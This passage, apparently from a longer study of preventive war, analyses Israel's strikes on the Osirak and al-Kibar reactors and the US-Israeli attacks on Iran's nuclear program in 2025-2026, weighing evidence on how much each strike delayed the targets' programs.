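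Lastly, the rule compares striking now with doing nothing, but a government can also wait. In the reactor example, striking now leaves an expected loss of 40, made up of the 30 that the strike fails to avert and its cost of 10. If the program has an even chance of collapsing by itself within a year, and the attacker can strike later on the same terms if it doesn't, waiting lowers the expected loss to 20. Waiting is still better unless the chance that the rival will finish a bomb undetected during the year is more than one in three.

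In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model the decision whether to attack a nuclear program preventively. One state may invest in a program, and the other has only imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Unless they reach a deal, the observer attacks only when a bomb seems imminent. Sometimes it waits too long and the rival gets the bomb by surprise, and sometimes it attacks a program that was further from success than it seemed. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. A likely reason is that an observer who trusts its intelligence can wait longer to attack, which makes the early years of a program safer for the state pursuing it.

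## Strikes on a single reactor: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Waiting makes sense only while a later strike would be no harder. When Israel struck reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, it expected a strike to become much harder soon because each country was about to load fuel into a new reactor. Each program depended on one large building above ground, and neither country could match Israel's air force. These raids are the closest real cases to the isolated reactor in the decision rule.

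The two raids were peacetime strikes only loosely speaking. Iraq never signed an armistice with Israel after the 1948–49 war. Ford (2005), a US Air Force pilot who interviewed Israeli officials for *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, reports that Israeli policymakers considered the 1981 raid lawful because the two countries were still at war. Syria signed an armistice with Israel but never made peace. Still, neither raid was part of an ongoing campaign, unlike the American bombing of Iraq in 1991.

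### The reactor and its safeguards

By 1974 Iraq had a small Soviet research reactor and had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). That year it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), that reactor could have supplied five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor whose fuel sat in a pool of ordinary water. Such reactors have few spare neutrons for turning uranium into plutonium. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein nevertheless called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

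Iraq could have tried to get bomb material from the reactor in two ways. One was to divert the fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 percent. France had delivered about 12 kilograms by 1980, roughly half of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as enough for one bomb. The other was to place natural uranium in or around the reactor's core and later separate the plutonium that formed there.

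Estimates of how much plutonium this would yield vary by a factor of ten. The table uses figures from Reiter and from the CIA's declassified assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), and adds the time needed to collect 5 kilograms. Five kilograms is enough only for a sophisticated bomb design, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
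| CIA, uranium in empty core positions | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| CIA, uranium blanket around the core | Up to 10 kg | 6 months |

The higher figures were realistic only if Iraq could cheat on a large scale undetected. The CIA's analysts thought a blanket would be very hard to hide from the IAEA or the French. A blanket would also have required about six loads of French fuel instead of the normal three or four. Reiter adds that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks. The head of the French atomic agency, quoted in JTA's *Head of French Atomic Agency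 Says Iraq Could Not Have Used Reactor*, said that Iraq would first have had to dismiss the French staff, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics argued that Iraq could evade inspection by moving plutonium between visits, blacking out the cameras on the pretext of an air-raid precaution, or keeping inspectors away, as it did for several months after an Iranian raid in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This is a good answer for the reactor's early years, when Iraq would have depended on France for every load of fuel, but a weaker one for the longer term, since the contract guaranteed French access only until 1989.

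### Sabotage, an Iranian raid and a divided cabinet

Israel spent about seven years trying to stop Iraq's reactor project by other means, without success. Ford lists more than a dozen approaches to French leaders, along with appeals to Italy, West Germany, Iran and the United States. Israeli agents may also have been behind a series of attacks, though Ford cautions that some may not have been Israel's work. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor's core at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, days before it was due to leave for Iraq. An Egyptian scientist working for Iraq was murdered in Paris in June 1980, and in August bombs went off at an Italian company that was supplying laboratories.

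Israel may also have encouraged Iran's raid of September 30, 1980. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Israel's head of military intelligence had urged Iran to bomb Osirak. The two Iranian jets did only minor damage, even though the building was large and stood in the open, which showed that hitting the site would not necessarily put the reactor out of action. Iraq responded by protecting the site with earthen berms and camouflage, which made it a somewhat harder target.

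At a cabinet meeting on October 14, 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin favored military action against the Iraqi reactor but wanted more talks with France and the United States. Israel's ambassador in Washington then reported that Iraq had received weapons-grade uranium, and at an emergency meeting Begin urged the cabinet to approve in principle the destruction of the reactor.

The strike on Iraq's reactor faced strong opposition within Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* names as opponents Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin (a former chief of staff), the heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence, and two former defense ministers, Ezer Weizman and Shimon Peres. They doubted that the mission would succeed and worried about the pilots, international censure and the new peace with Egypt. Much of their concern was about how other countries would react, not only about Iraq's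 ability to retaliate.

Israel's 1981 election explains the timing of the raid better than it explains Begin's decision to attack. Ford argues that domestic politics was Begin's main reason for ordering the raid. In May 1981 Begin was behind Peres in the polls, with inflation above 100 percent, and he believed that Peres would not attack even if diplomacy failed. Israelis voted on June 30, about three weeks after the raid. Begin's situation resembles Powell's case of a faction that chooses force partly to stay in power. But Begin had worried about the reactor since taking office in 1977, and he had pressed for the attack eight months before the raid.

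Israel also faced a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was fueled and running would have spread fallout to Baghdad (Air Force Magazine, 2012). Israeli leaders had made this deadline clear to the Americans. In a cable quoted in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, Ambassador Samuel Lewis wrote that a year of talks had left him in "no doubt" that Israel would destroy the reactor before it became operational.

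Israel set this deadline so that it could strike without causing a radiological disaster, and the date had little to do with how close Iraq was to a bomb. Even on the Israeli estimate, Iraq would have needed months of undetected operation after startup, followed by reprocessing and weapon design. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, an extract from Ford's thesis published by History News Network, holds that all of Begin's intelligence indicated there was still time for other means.

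### The raid of June 7, 1981

For several years Israel had reason to strike Iraq's reactor but could barely do so. In 1977 its best aircraft for the job, the F-4 Phantom, could only just reach a target more than 1,000 kilometers away. Planners also considered a commando raid but estimated that it would take well over 200 people, with a high risk of casualties and leaks. By 1981 Israel had F-15s and F-16s, which could make the trip without refueling and which no other country in the region had.

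Eight F-16s, escorted by F-15s, bombed the reactor in less than two minutes, and all the aircraft returned. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). The raid worked because the most important parts, the containment vessel and the control room, were above ground. The CIA found that the bombs had destroyed both, while the many components below ground had suffered little or no damage.

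Iraq, bogged down in its war with Iran, did not retaliate. The CIA described its first response as uncharacteristically restrained. Iraqi diplomats accepted a compromise Security Council resolution that condemned Israel without imposing sanctions. Saddam then publicly asked other countries to help the Arabs acquire nuclear weapons, which lost Iraq some of the sympathy its restraint had won.

### Did the raid keep Iraq from a bomb?

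Almost every government, including the United States, condemned the 1981 attack. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* recounts that many people later came to see it as a milestone in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that opinion has more recently begun to turn critical again. The favorable view rests on the timing of the 1991 Gulf War. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official quoted by Reiter, argued that the raid delayed Saddam just long enough to leave him without a bomb when the war came, and that sanctions and inspections then kept him from ever getting one. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years, while Ford puts it at five to ten.

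Jeremy Tamsett makes the best technical case that the 1981 strike caused a long delay in Iraq's weapons program, an argument Reiter presents in order to rebut. France declined to replace the destroyed reactor, although Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. Iraq had to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which consumed enormous resources and had still not produced a bomb by 1991.

Reiter replies that Iraq could not have used the reactor to make a plutonium bomb anyway. Tamsett assumed that the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times the Israeli estimate. Inspectors and French technicians would probably have caught any attempt, and France would have stopped supplying fuel. France was also moving toward supplying a new fuel enriched to only 7 percent, which was useless for a bomb and poorly suited to making plutonium. In 1991 Iraq had still not solved several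 problems common to both kinds of bomb, including the explosive lenses that compress the core and the device that starts the chain reaction. On this view, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even without the Israeli strike. The evidence on the reactor favors Reiter, though he has to assume that France would have resisted pressure from Iraq, a major oil supplier and arms customer, for a decade.

The raid's effect on Saddam's intentions may have mattered more than the loss of the reactor. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without "something to deter them with" and ordered him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on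 elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build them with walls that would blow away but leave the frame standing, so that they could be repaired quickly.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further than Reiter. Using new Iraqi sources, she concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons program "that did not previously exist". Before 1981 the Iraqi effort had been drifting, and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", as *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* (The National Interest) puts it in summarizing her article. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak mainly for experience it could later use in a better reactor free of inspections. In 2005 Reiter had thought it "probably an overstatement" to say that the weapons program began only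 after the raid, and he dated Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979.

His source for that order was Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability is in doubt. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called Hamza a "professional liar", and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, later concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate. But other former Iraqi scientists also had a motive to present their work as a response to Israeli aggression. Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter agree that Saddam committed far more to the effort after June 1981, and disagree mainly about how extensive it had been before then.

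The best-known figures for this growth are an insider's rough impression of a large expansion, and they cannot show how much of it the raid caused. Reiter writes that the program went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Hamza gave the same numbers in an interview, speaking of what "we" had before and after the bombing. But in the material Ford used, Hamza put the staff at 12,000 within six years of the raid, with the same $10 billion. The figures also compare a program at its start with one that had grown for years, and some of that growth would probably have happened without the raid, since the Iranian revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb.

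A State Department assessment of August 17, 1981, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have heightened Iraq's interest in eventually acquiring a weapon. But in June 1983 the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. Its analysts thought that a bomb would depend on a foreign supplier selling Iraq another reactor, so they looked mainly at reactors while Iraq was turning to enrichment. Braut-Hegghammer warns that strikes can create this kind of false security.

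By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans to build 1,000 in secret. Jafar expected them to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and could have made enough for three a year from 1997. Iraq still had the French uranium fuel, which had survived the raid that destroyed the reactor. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, its scientists began a crash effort to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection, but the war stopped them.

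The raid therefore did cause a kind of delay, and Braut-Hegghammer accepts that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. But it replaced a slow route under foreign supervision with a hidden one that might well have succeeded in the mid-1990s. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the Iraqi program, and these happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

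In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examine 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. They find that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because aircraft missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. This is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's finding, since a strike can slow a program at first and still make the government more determined to finish it.

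Kreps and Fuhrmann also point out that the strikes that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification and other governments are most likely to object. Striking that early raises the risk of hitting a program that would never have produced a weapon. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, Israel may have done something close to that in 1981.

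### The reactor at al-Kibar

Other governments learned from Osirak, but Israel carried out another raid on a single reactor in Syria in 2007. Ford's thesis, finished three years earlier, quotes the strategist Eliot Cohen, who declared that the days of such raids on "a single, easily located, and above-surface nuclear facility" were over.

Syria had learned only part of the lesson from Iraq. It hid its reactor but did not disperse the program or put the building deep underground. The site, usually called al-Kibar, lay near the Euphrates in the eastern desert. Plain outer walls and a roof disguised the reactor's shape, and Syria kept visible air defenses away because they would have attracted attention. These measures protected the reactor well while it was undiscovered, but left it nearly defenseless once Israel found it.

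The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), written by a former Israeli military intelligence analyst, links the discovery of Syria's reactor to an earlier failure. Israeli intelligence had missed a Libyan weapons program, which the United States and Britain ended in 2003, and then searched Syria much more carefully. According to later press accounts, the decisive evidence came in early 2007, when Israeli agents in Vienna copied photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed the inside of a reactor under construction.

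The evidence of North Korean help was strong. In April 2008 American intelligence officials released some of the photographs and compared the Syrian reactor with the North Korean one at Yongbyon. Both had the same gas-cooled, graphite design and a similar arrangement of openings for fuel and control rods. Another photograph showed the head of the Syrian commission with a man officials identified as a manager from Yongbyon's fuel plant. North Korea was the only country known to have built a reactor of this kind in decades.

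This was also the general type of reactor that Iraq had wanted from France. It runs on natural uranium, so Syria would not have needed enriched fuel from abroad, and it is well suited to making plutonium. No foreign technicians were there to report on it, and no inspectors knew of it. So there was much more reason to suspect a military purpose than at Osirak. Even so, the American officials had high confidence only that the building was a reactor. They had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead.

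After President Bush declined to bomb the site, Israel bombed it shortly after midnight on September 6, 2007. The BESA Center describes a force of four F-15s that flew about 600 kilometers, supported by electronic jamming of Syrian radar. The reactor was close to operation but had no fuel in it, so the same deadline applied as in 1981. The bombs wrecked the reactor, and Syria soon cleared the ruins and put up a new building there.

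That made the IAEA's work difficult. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli munitions, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria refused further access to the site and to three others that seemed connected with it. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. The agency's board then found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. The IAEA's conclusion supported Israel's main claim about the building but did not establish what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

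### Silence as a way to avoid a war

Begin's government announced the 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor in less than a day, according to The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears*. After the 2007 strike in Syria, Israel said nothing, and its military censor kept Israeli media from reporting its role. The United States kept quiet until the April 2008 briefing, and Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018.

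Israel stayed silent about the 2007 raid to make it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Syria had chemical weapons and missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and Israeli leaders thought the raid might start a war. They reasoned that Assad would be more likely to retaliate if Israel publicly humiliated him, and that he could play down the attack if nobody claimed it. Syria first complained that Israeli aircraft had violated its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land. Assad later said that they had hit an unused military building.

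Silence worked in 2007 partly because Syria's reactor was secret. Assad could not have said what he was avenging without admitting that Syria had broken its NPT commitments. Silence would have been useless in 1981 because Osirak was public knowledge and the dead included a French engineer. Assad's denial also limited the diplomatic backlash against Israel. The BESA Center calls the reaction to the Syrian raid minimal, compared with global condemnation in 1981.

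We cannot tell how much Israel's silence helped, because Assad had other reasons not to retaliate. He would probably have lost a war with Israel, and retaliation would not have restored the reactor. But the effort Israel put into staying silent shows that its leaders took conventional retaliation seriously, even from a much weaker state. In terms of the decision rule, they went ahead after finding a way to lower r, the chance of retaliation, without giving up much. That supports the idea behind premise 3, that leaders weigh a target's power to hit back, but it also shows that an attacker can sometimes manage the risk. Even Syria, the more dangerous of the two targets, had no weapons worse than chemical ones to threaten Israel with.

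### Why Iraq rebuilt and Syria did not

Iraq began to rebuild its program within months after the strike, in secret and by a different route. Syria is not known to have rebuilt anything, though it had more than three years to start before its civil war broke out in 2011.

In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may have trouble finding suppliers. A state that is mastering the whole process has experts and officials with a stake in carrying on, and it can replace what it lost more quickly. This explanation fits Syria well but Iraq less well, because the CIA judged that Iraq's program was still "rudimentary" a few months before the raid. Something other than the stage of the program must explain why the two strikes had different effects.

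Iraq was probably better able than Syria to continue its nuclear program after the strike because it had more money and more suppliers. It had oil income, though the war with Iran had reduced it, and many companies and governments wanted its business. Italy had already built laboratories there, and the CIA predicted in 1983 that neither Italy nor France would cut off nuclear trade altogether. During the 1980s Iraq bought uranium from Brazil, Portugal and Niger and centrifuge technology from West Germany. It also still had several hundred trained people after the raid. Syria was much poorer and had relied on North Korea to design and build its reactor. After 2007 Israel and the United States knew about North Korea's role and were watching for further involvement, so a second North Korean reactor would have been very hard to hide.

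The two leaders' situations also differed. Saddam was fighting a long war, wanted to lead the Arab world and had suffered a public humiliation. He could also hide his new program behind his cooperation with inspectors at the old site. Assad had no public defeat to avenge, partly because Israel stayed silent about the strike, and he already had chemical weapons as a deterrent. He never admitted that the reactor existed, so analysts can only infer why he did not replace it.

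The civil war then ended whatever chance remained. Islamic State fighters seized the area around al-Kibar in 2014 and held it for about three years. Defenders of the raid argue that without it the group might have captured a working reactor. No one in Israel could have foreseen this in 2007, just as no one in 1981 could have foreseen Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Both raids gained time, and in both countries a later war did much to determine how useful that time was.

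## Iran in 2025 and 2026: the strongest state yet struck

Iran is the hardest case for premise 1, that only weak, non-nuclear states get struck. Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. Iraq and Syria had each lost one unfueled reactor, and neither hit back. Iran is much larger, with about 90 million people, and in June 2025 it had three working enrichment plants (one inside a mountain), a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and missiles that could reach any city in Israel.

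### How Iran became vulnerable

Iran had long relied on others to deter Israel, above all Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it had armed with tens of thousands of rockets. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and that autumn it destroyed much of the group's arsenal. In December Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, which cut Iran's main supply route to Lebanon. Israel then bombed what remained of Syria's air defenses, opening a direct flight path to Iran. Iran had also fired missiles directly at Israel in April and October 2024. They did little damage, and Israel responded to the October attack by knocking out much of Iran's long-range air defense.

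By June 2025, Iran could still hurt Israel, but it could not keep Israeli aircraft out, and Hezbollah could not open a second front. In the decision rule, the expected harm from retaliation (r × H) had fallen, and the share of the danger that a strike could remove (s) had risen. Iran might eventually repair some of this damage, which gave Israel a reason to attack soon, whether or not Iran was near a bomb.

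The nuclear program was growing too. Ynet's *Iran increased stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons-grade levels* (2025) reports that, according to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium on June 13, 32.3 kilograms more than in the agency's May report. Diplomacy had stalled, and the BESA Center notes that Israel attacked one day after President Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran to reach an agreement expired.

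On June 12 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the bombing began that morning and they have still not seen the plant.

### The attacks of June 2025

Israel struck first, on June 13, 2025. Acting alone, it destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz and the power supply of the much larger plant beneath the same complex, but it did not damage Fordow, the plant inside a mountain. Only the United States had a conventional bomb designed for such a target, the 30,000-pound GBU-57, and the B-2 bombers to carry it. On June 22, seven B-2s dropped fourteen of these bombs on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed on June 24.

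The table lists the damage at each site as described in The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, which draws on the IAEA and on satellite analysis from November 2025.

| Site | Before the attacks | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, underground plant | 17,000 centrifuges, 13,500 of them running, enriching to 5 percent | Power supply destroyed; running centrifuges probably wrecked or badly damaged |
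| Natanz, pilot plant | A few hundred centrifuges, some enriching to 60 percent | Destroyed |
| Fordow | About 2,000 running centrifuges, enriching to 60 percent | Ventilation shafts damaged; site dormant |
| Isfahan | Plant making uranium gas for the centrifuges; tunnels holding enriched uranium | Plant destroyed; uranium probably intact |

Iran's retaliation was far heavier than anything Israel had faced after the earlier raids. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. The BESA Center calls the retaliation massive but "largely without result", which is fair as a military judgment, since the missiles did not slow the Israeli campaign. The United States had dropped the heaviest bombs, but in 2025 Iran fired only a single salvo against it, at an air base in Qatar, after giving notice, and killed no one.

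### Estimates of the delay

Officials and analysts disagreed from the start about how much time the attacks had bought.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | June 2025 | Enrichment sites "obliterated" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Many years |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | One to two years |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early assessment | June 2025 | A few months |
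| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Some enrichment possible again within months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding an enrichment industry takes years, but setting up a few hundred centrifuges in a hidden hall might take only months.

The evidence on the industry now favors the longer estimates. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) found that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. The attacks also severely damaged Iran's ability to make new ones, according to Iran International's report on the same analysis. In October 2026 Grossi still saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*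 (2026). Iran may have decided not to rebuild where satellites could watch and bombers could return. Either way, its known plants have been out of action for well over a year.

The shorter estimates remain plausible for a small, hidden effort, because of the uranium.

### Why the uranium matters more than the centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, there is one for every nine. Enriching uranium to 60 percent therefore removes nearly all of the uranium-238 and takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

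The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, or about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran's 440.9 kilograms at that enrichment would be enough for ten bombs. A rough calculation suggests that a single group of 164 advanced centrifuges, the size used at the Natanz pilot plant, could enrich enough of this uranium to weapons grade for one bomb in about a month. Iran lost more than 100 times as many centrifuges.

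Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has that many left. The figure of 22,000 covers only installed machines. Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) says it then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing and can never reconstruct the total. Iran could have put some in storage over the next three years. It lost the plant that made uranium gas, but that matters little for this purpose because the 60 percent stock is already a gas.

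The uranium probably survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms lie buried at Isfahan and perhaps up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. The uranium is stored as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

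Even with weapons-grade uranium, Iran would have to turn the gas into metal and build a warhead to make a bomb, and Israel killed a number of its leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. Kayhan Life's *Checking Iran's enriched uranium stock is long overdue, IAEA report says* recounts that the IAEA had found no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. But the EU (2026) notes that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced so much highly enriched uranium, and it sees no credible civilian reason for it.

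An attacker can find a large plant but may have no good way to destroy a few dozen cylinders in a deep tunnel. In the decision rule, s was high for Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale and low for its ability to make a first few bombs.

### The war that began on February 28, 2026

The United States and Iran held three rounds of indirect talks in February 2026. Washington wanted Iran to give up enrichment completely, cut back its long-range missiles and stop supporting armed groups abroad, but Iran would discuss only nuclear matters. The Indian Express reports that Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material, and that independent experts rejected the claim. Witkoff's claim is hard to reconcile with the condition of Iran's known plants, unless he had evidence of a hidden one.

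On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump said the objective was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", while Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of an existential threat. The word "imminent" implies preemption, but the nuclear danger they described lay in the future. American officials also spoke of regime change. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

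The campaign at first largely spared what was left of Iran's nuclear program, according to Reuters (2026). Reuters also reported that Grossi told the IAEA's board on March 2 that he had no indication of damage to any nuclear site, although he had not been able to reach Iran's regulators. Moments later, it reported, Iran's ambassador said that the attackers had hit Natanz the day before. By October nuclear facilities had come under attack in this war too, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

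The most obvious new nuclear target was Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz that Iran has been digging under an estimated 80 to 100 meters of granite. The attackers did not strike it in June 2025. In late November 2026 Trump said the United States would hit it if strikes resumed (Israel National News, *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*), so he evidently did not think it had been put out of use.

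In Prebeck's terms, the 2025 campaign was mainly a preventive strike, and it stopped after twelve days. The 2026 attack was a preventive war because it targeted the government itself. Iran fought on, and since the spring the United States has had to choose, as Prebeck warned, between withdrawing and committing more forces.

### Iran's retaliation and the costs

Iran responded more widely in 2026 than in 2025, when it attacked Israel and made only a token attack on an American base. Within hours it launched missiles and drones at Israel, and explosions were heard at American installations in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. Attacks on the Gulf states continued during truces. In early June Iranian drones heavily damaged a passenger terminal at Kuwait's main airport, killing one person and wounding dozens, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities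 hit in war* (2026).

Iran did the most harm by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. It used mines, drones and small boats, which are much harder to eliminate than an air force. The restrictions also hurt countries that had no part in the decision to attack. The United States responded by blockading Iranian ports and providing naval escorts for tankers, but shipping is still at risk. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports, lists 17 attacks on ships in and around the strait from November 1 to 25. It also cites an estimate that regional oil flows, which had almost recovered by October, fell by about a fifth in early November. Iran has since threatened American-owned data centers in the region if the United States strikes again.

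The Pentagon said it had spent $48.3 billion on the war as of November. That figure excludes the cost of the worldwide rise in fuel prices, which many observers think contributed to Trump's party losing control of Congress that month. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports at least 8,000 deaths but cites no source for the figure.

Iran has suffered more. Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026), relaying Al Jazeera, reports annual inflation of 89 percent in October and a 112 percent rise in food prices. A weak state can do serious harm to a strong one and still suffer much more itself.

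### The position at the end of 2026

Neither side has won or settled. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June both broke down, and the United States restored its blockade in mid-July. Fighting has been intermittent since then. On November 17 American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island, and Iran launched drones toward Bahrain, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan were still mediating on December 1. The same day Trump said he no longer considered a deal necessary, and Iran's chief negotiator said his country could not accept "no war, no peace" indefinitely.

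The deadlock extends to the uranium. Iranian officials have rejected proposals to send it abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

The IAEA can say very little about Iran's nuclear program. It can assess damage to buildings from satellite images, but it has not been inside any of the seven nuclear facilities that the June 2025 attacks damaged. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency inspected only the Bushehr power station in the last quarter. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and was never the main concern. Under IAEA guidelines, the agency should check highly enriched uranium every month.

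As a result, the IAEA cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. It does not know exactly where the plant at Isfahan is, or whether there is nuclear material in it. It also cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This uncertainty is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

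Each side blames the other for the lack of inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and say that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out. Iran replies that it cannot readmit them while Trump threatens to bomb the same sites again. Its ambassador argued in November that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran has an interest in saying this, but the worry has some basis, since an inspection report that located the uranium would also help an attacker target it.

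### Did the first strike fail?

Eight months after Trump declared the enrichment sites obliterated, he went to war and gave the nuclear program as one of his reasons. In doing so, he seemed to admit that the first strike had failed. Iran kept its most valuable material, shut the inspectors out and continued digging at Pickaxe Mountain. It also filled the tunnel entrances at Isfahan with soil, apparently to protect them from air strikes and commando raids.

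Defenders of the strike can reply that its aim was delay, and by that standard it did well. Before the attack, Iran was adding a bomb's worth of 60 percent uranium about every five weeks, and it is not known to have produced any since. The second war is also poor evidence that the program had recovered, because the attackers struck Iran's leaders first and mostly left its nuclear sites alone. Trump and Netanyahu may simply have wanted more than delay and seen a chance to get it.

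I find this reply persuasive about the centrifuges but not about the program as a whole. The strike slowed the part of the program that inspectors could see and count, but it also left them unable to monitor the part that could produce a bomb soonest. The value of that delay also depends on what Iran would otherwise have done. US intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon in June 2025, so the strike may have delayed a bomb that Iran had not decided to make. The same doubt applies to Osirak, and both attacks gave the target a stronger motive to build a bomb. The BESA Center, which generally favors the Israeli strikes, calls the result in Iran mixed and warns that it may speed up secret work on a weapon.

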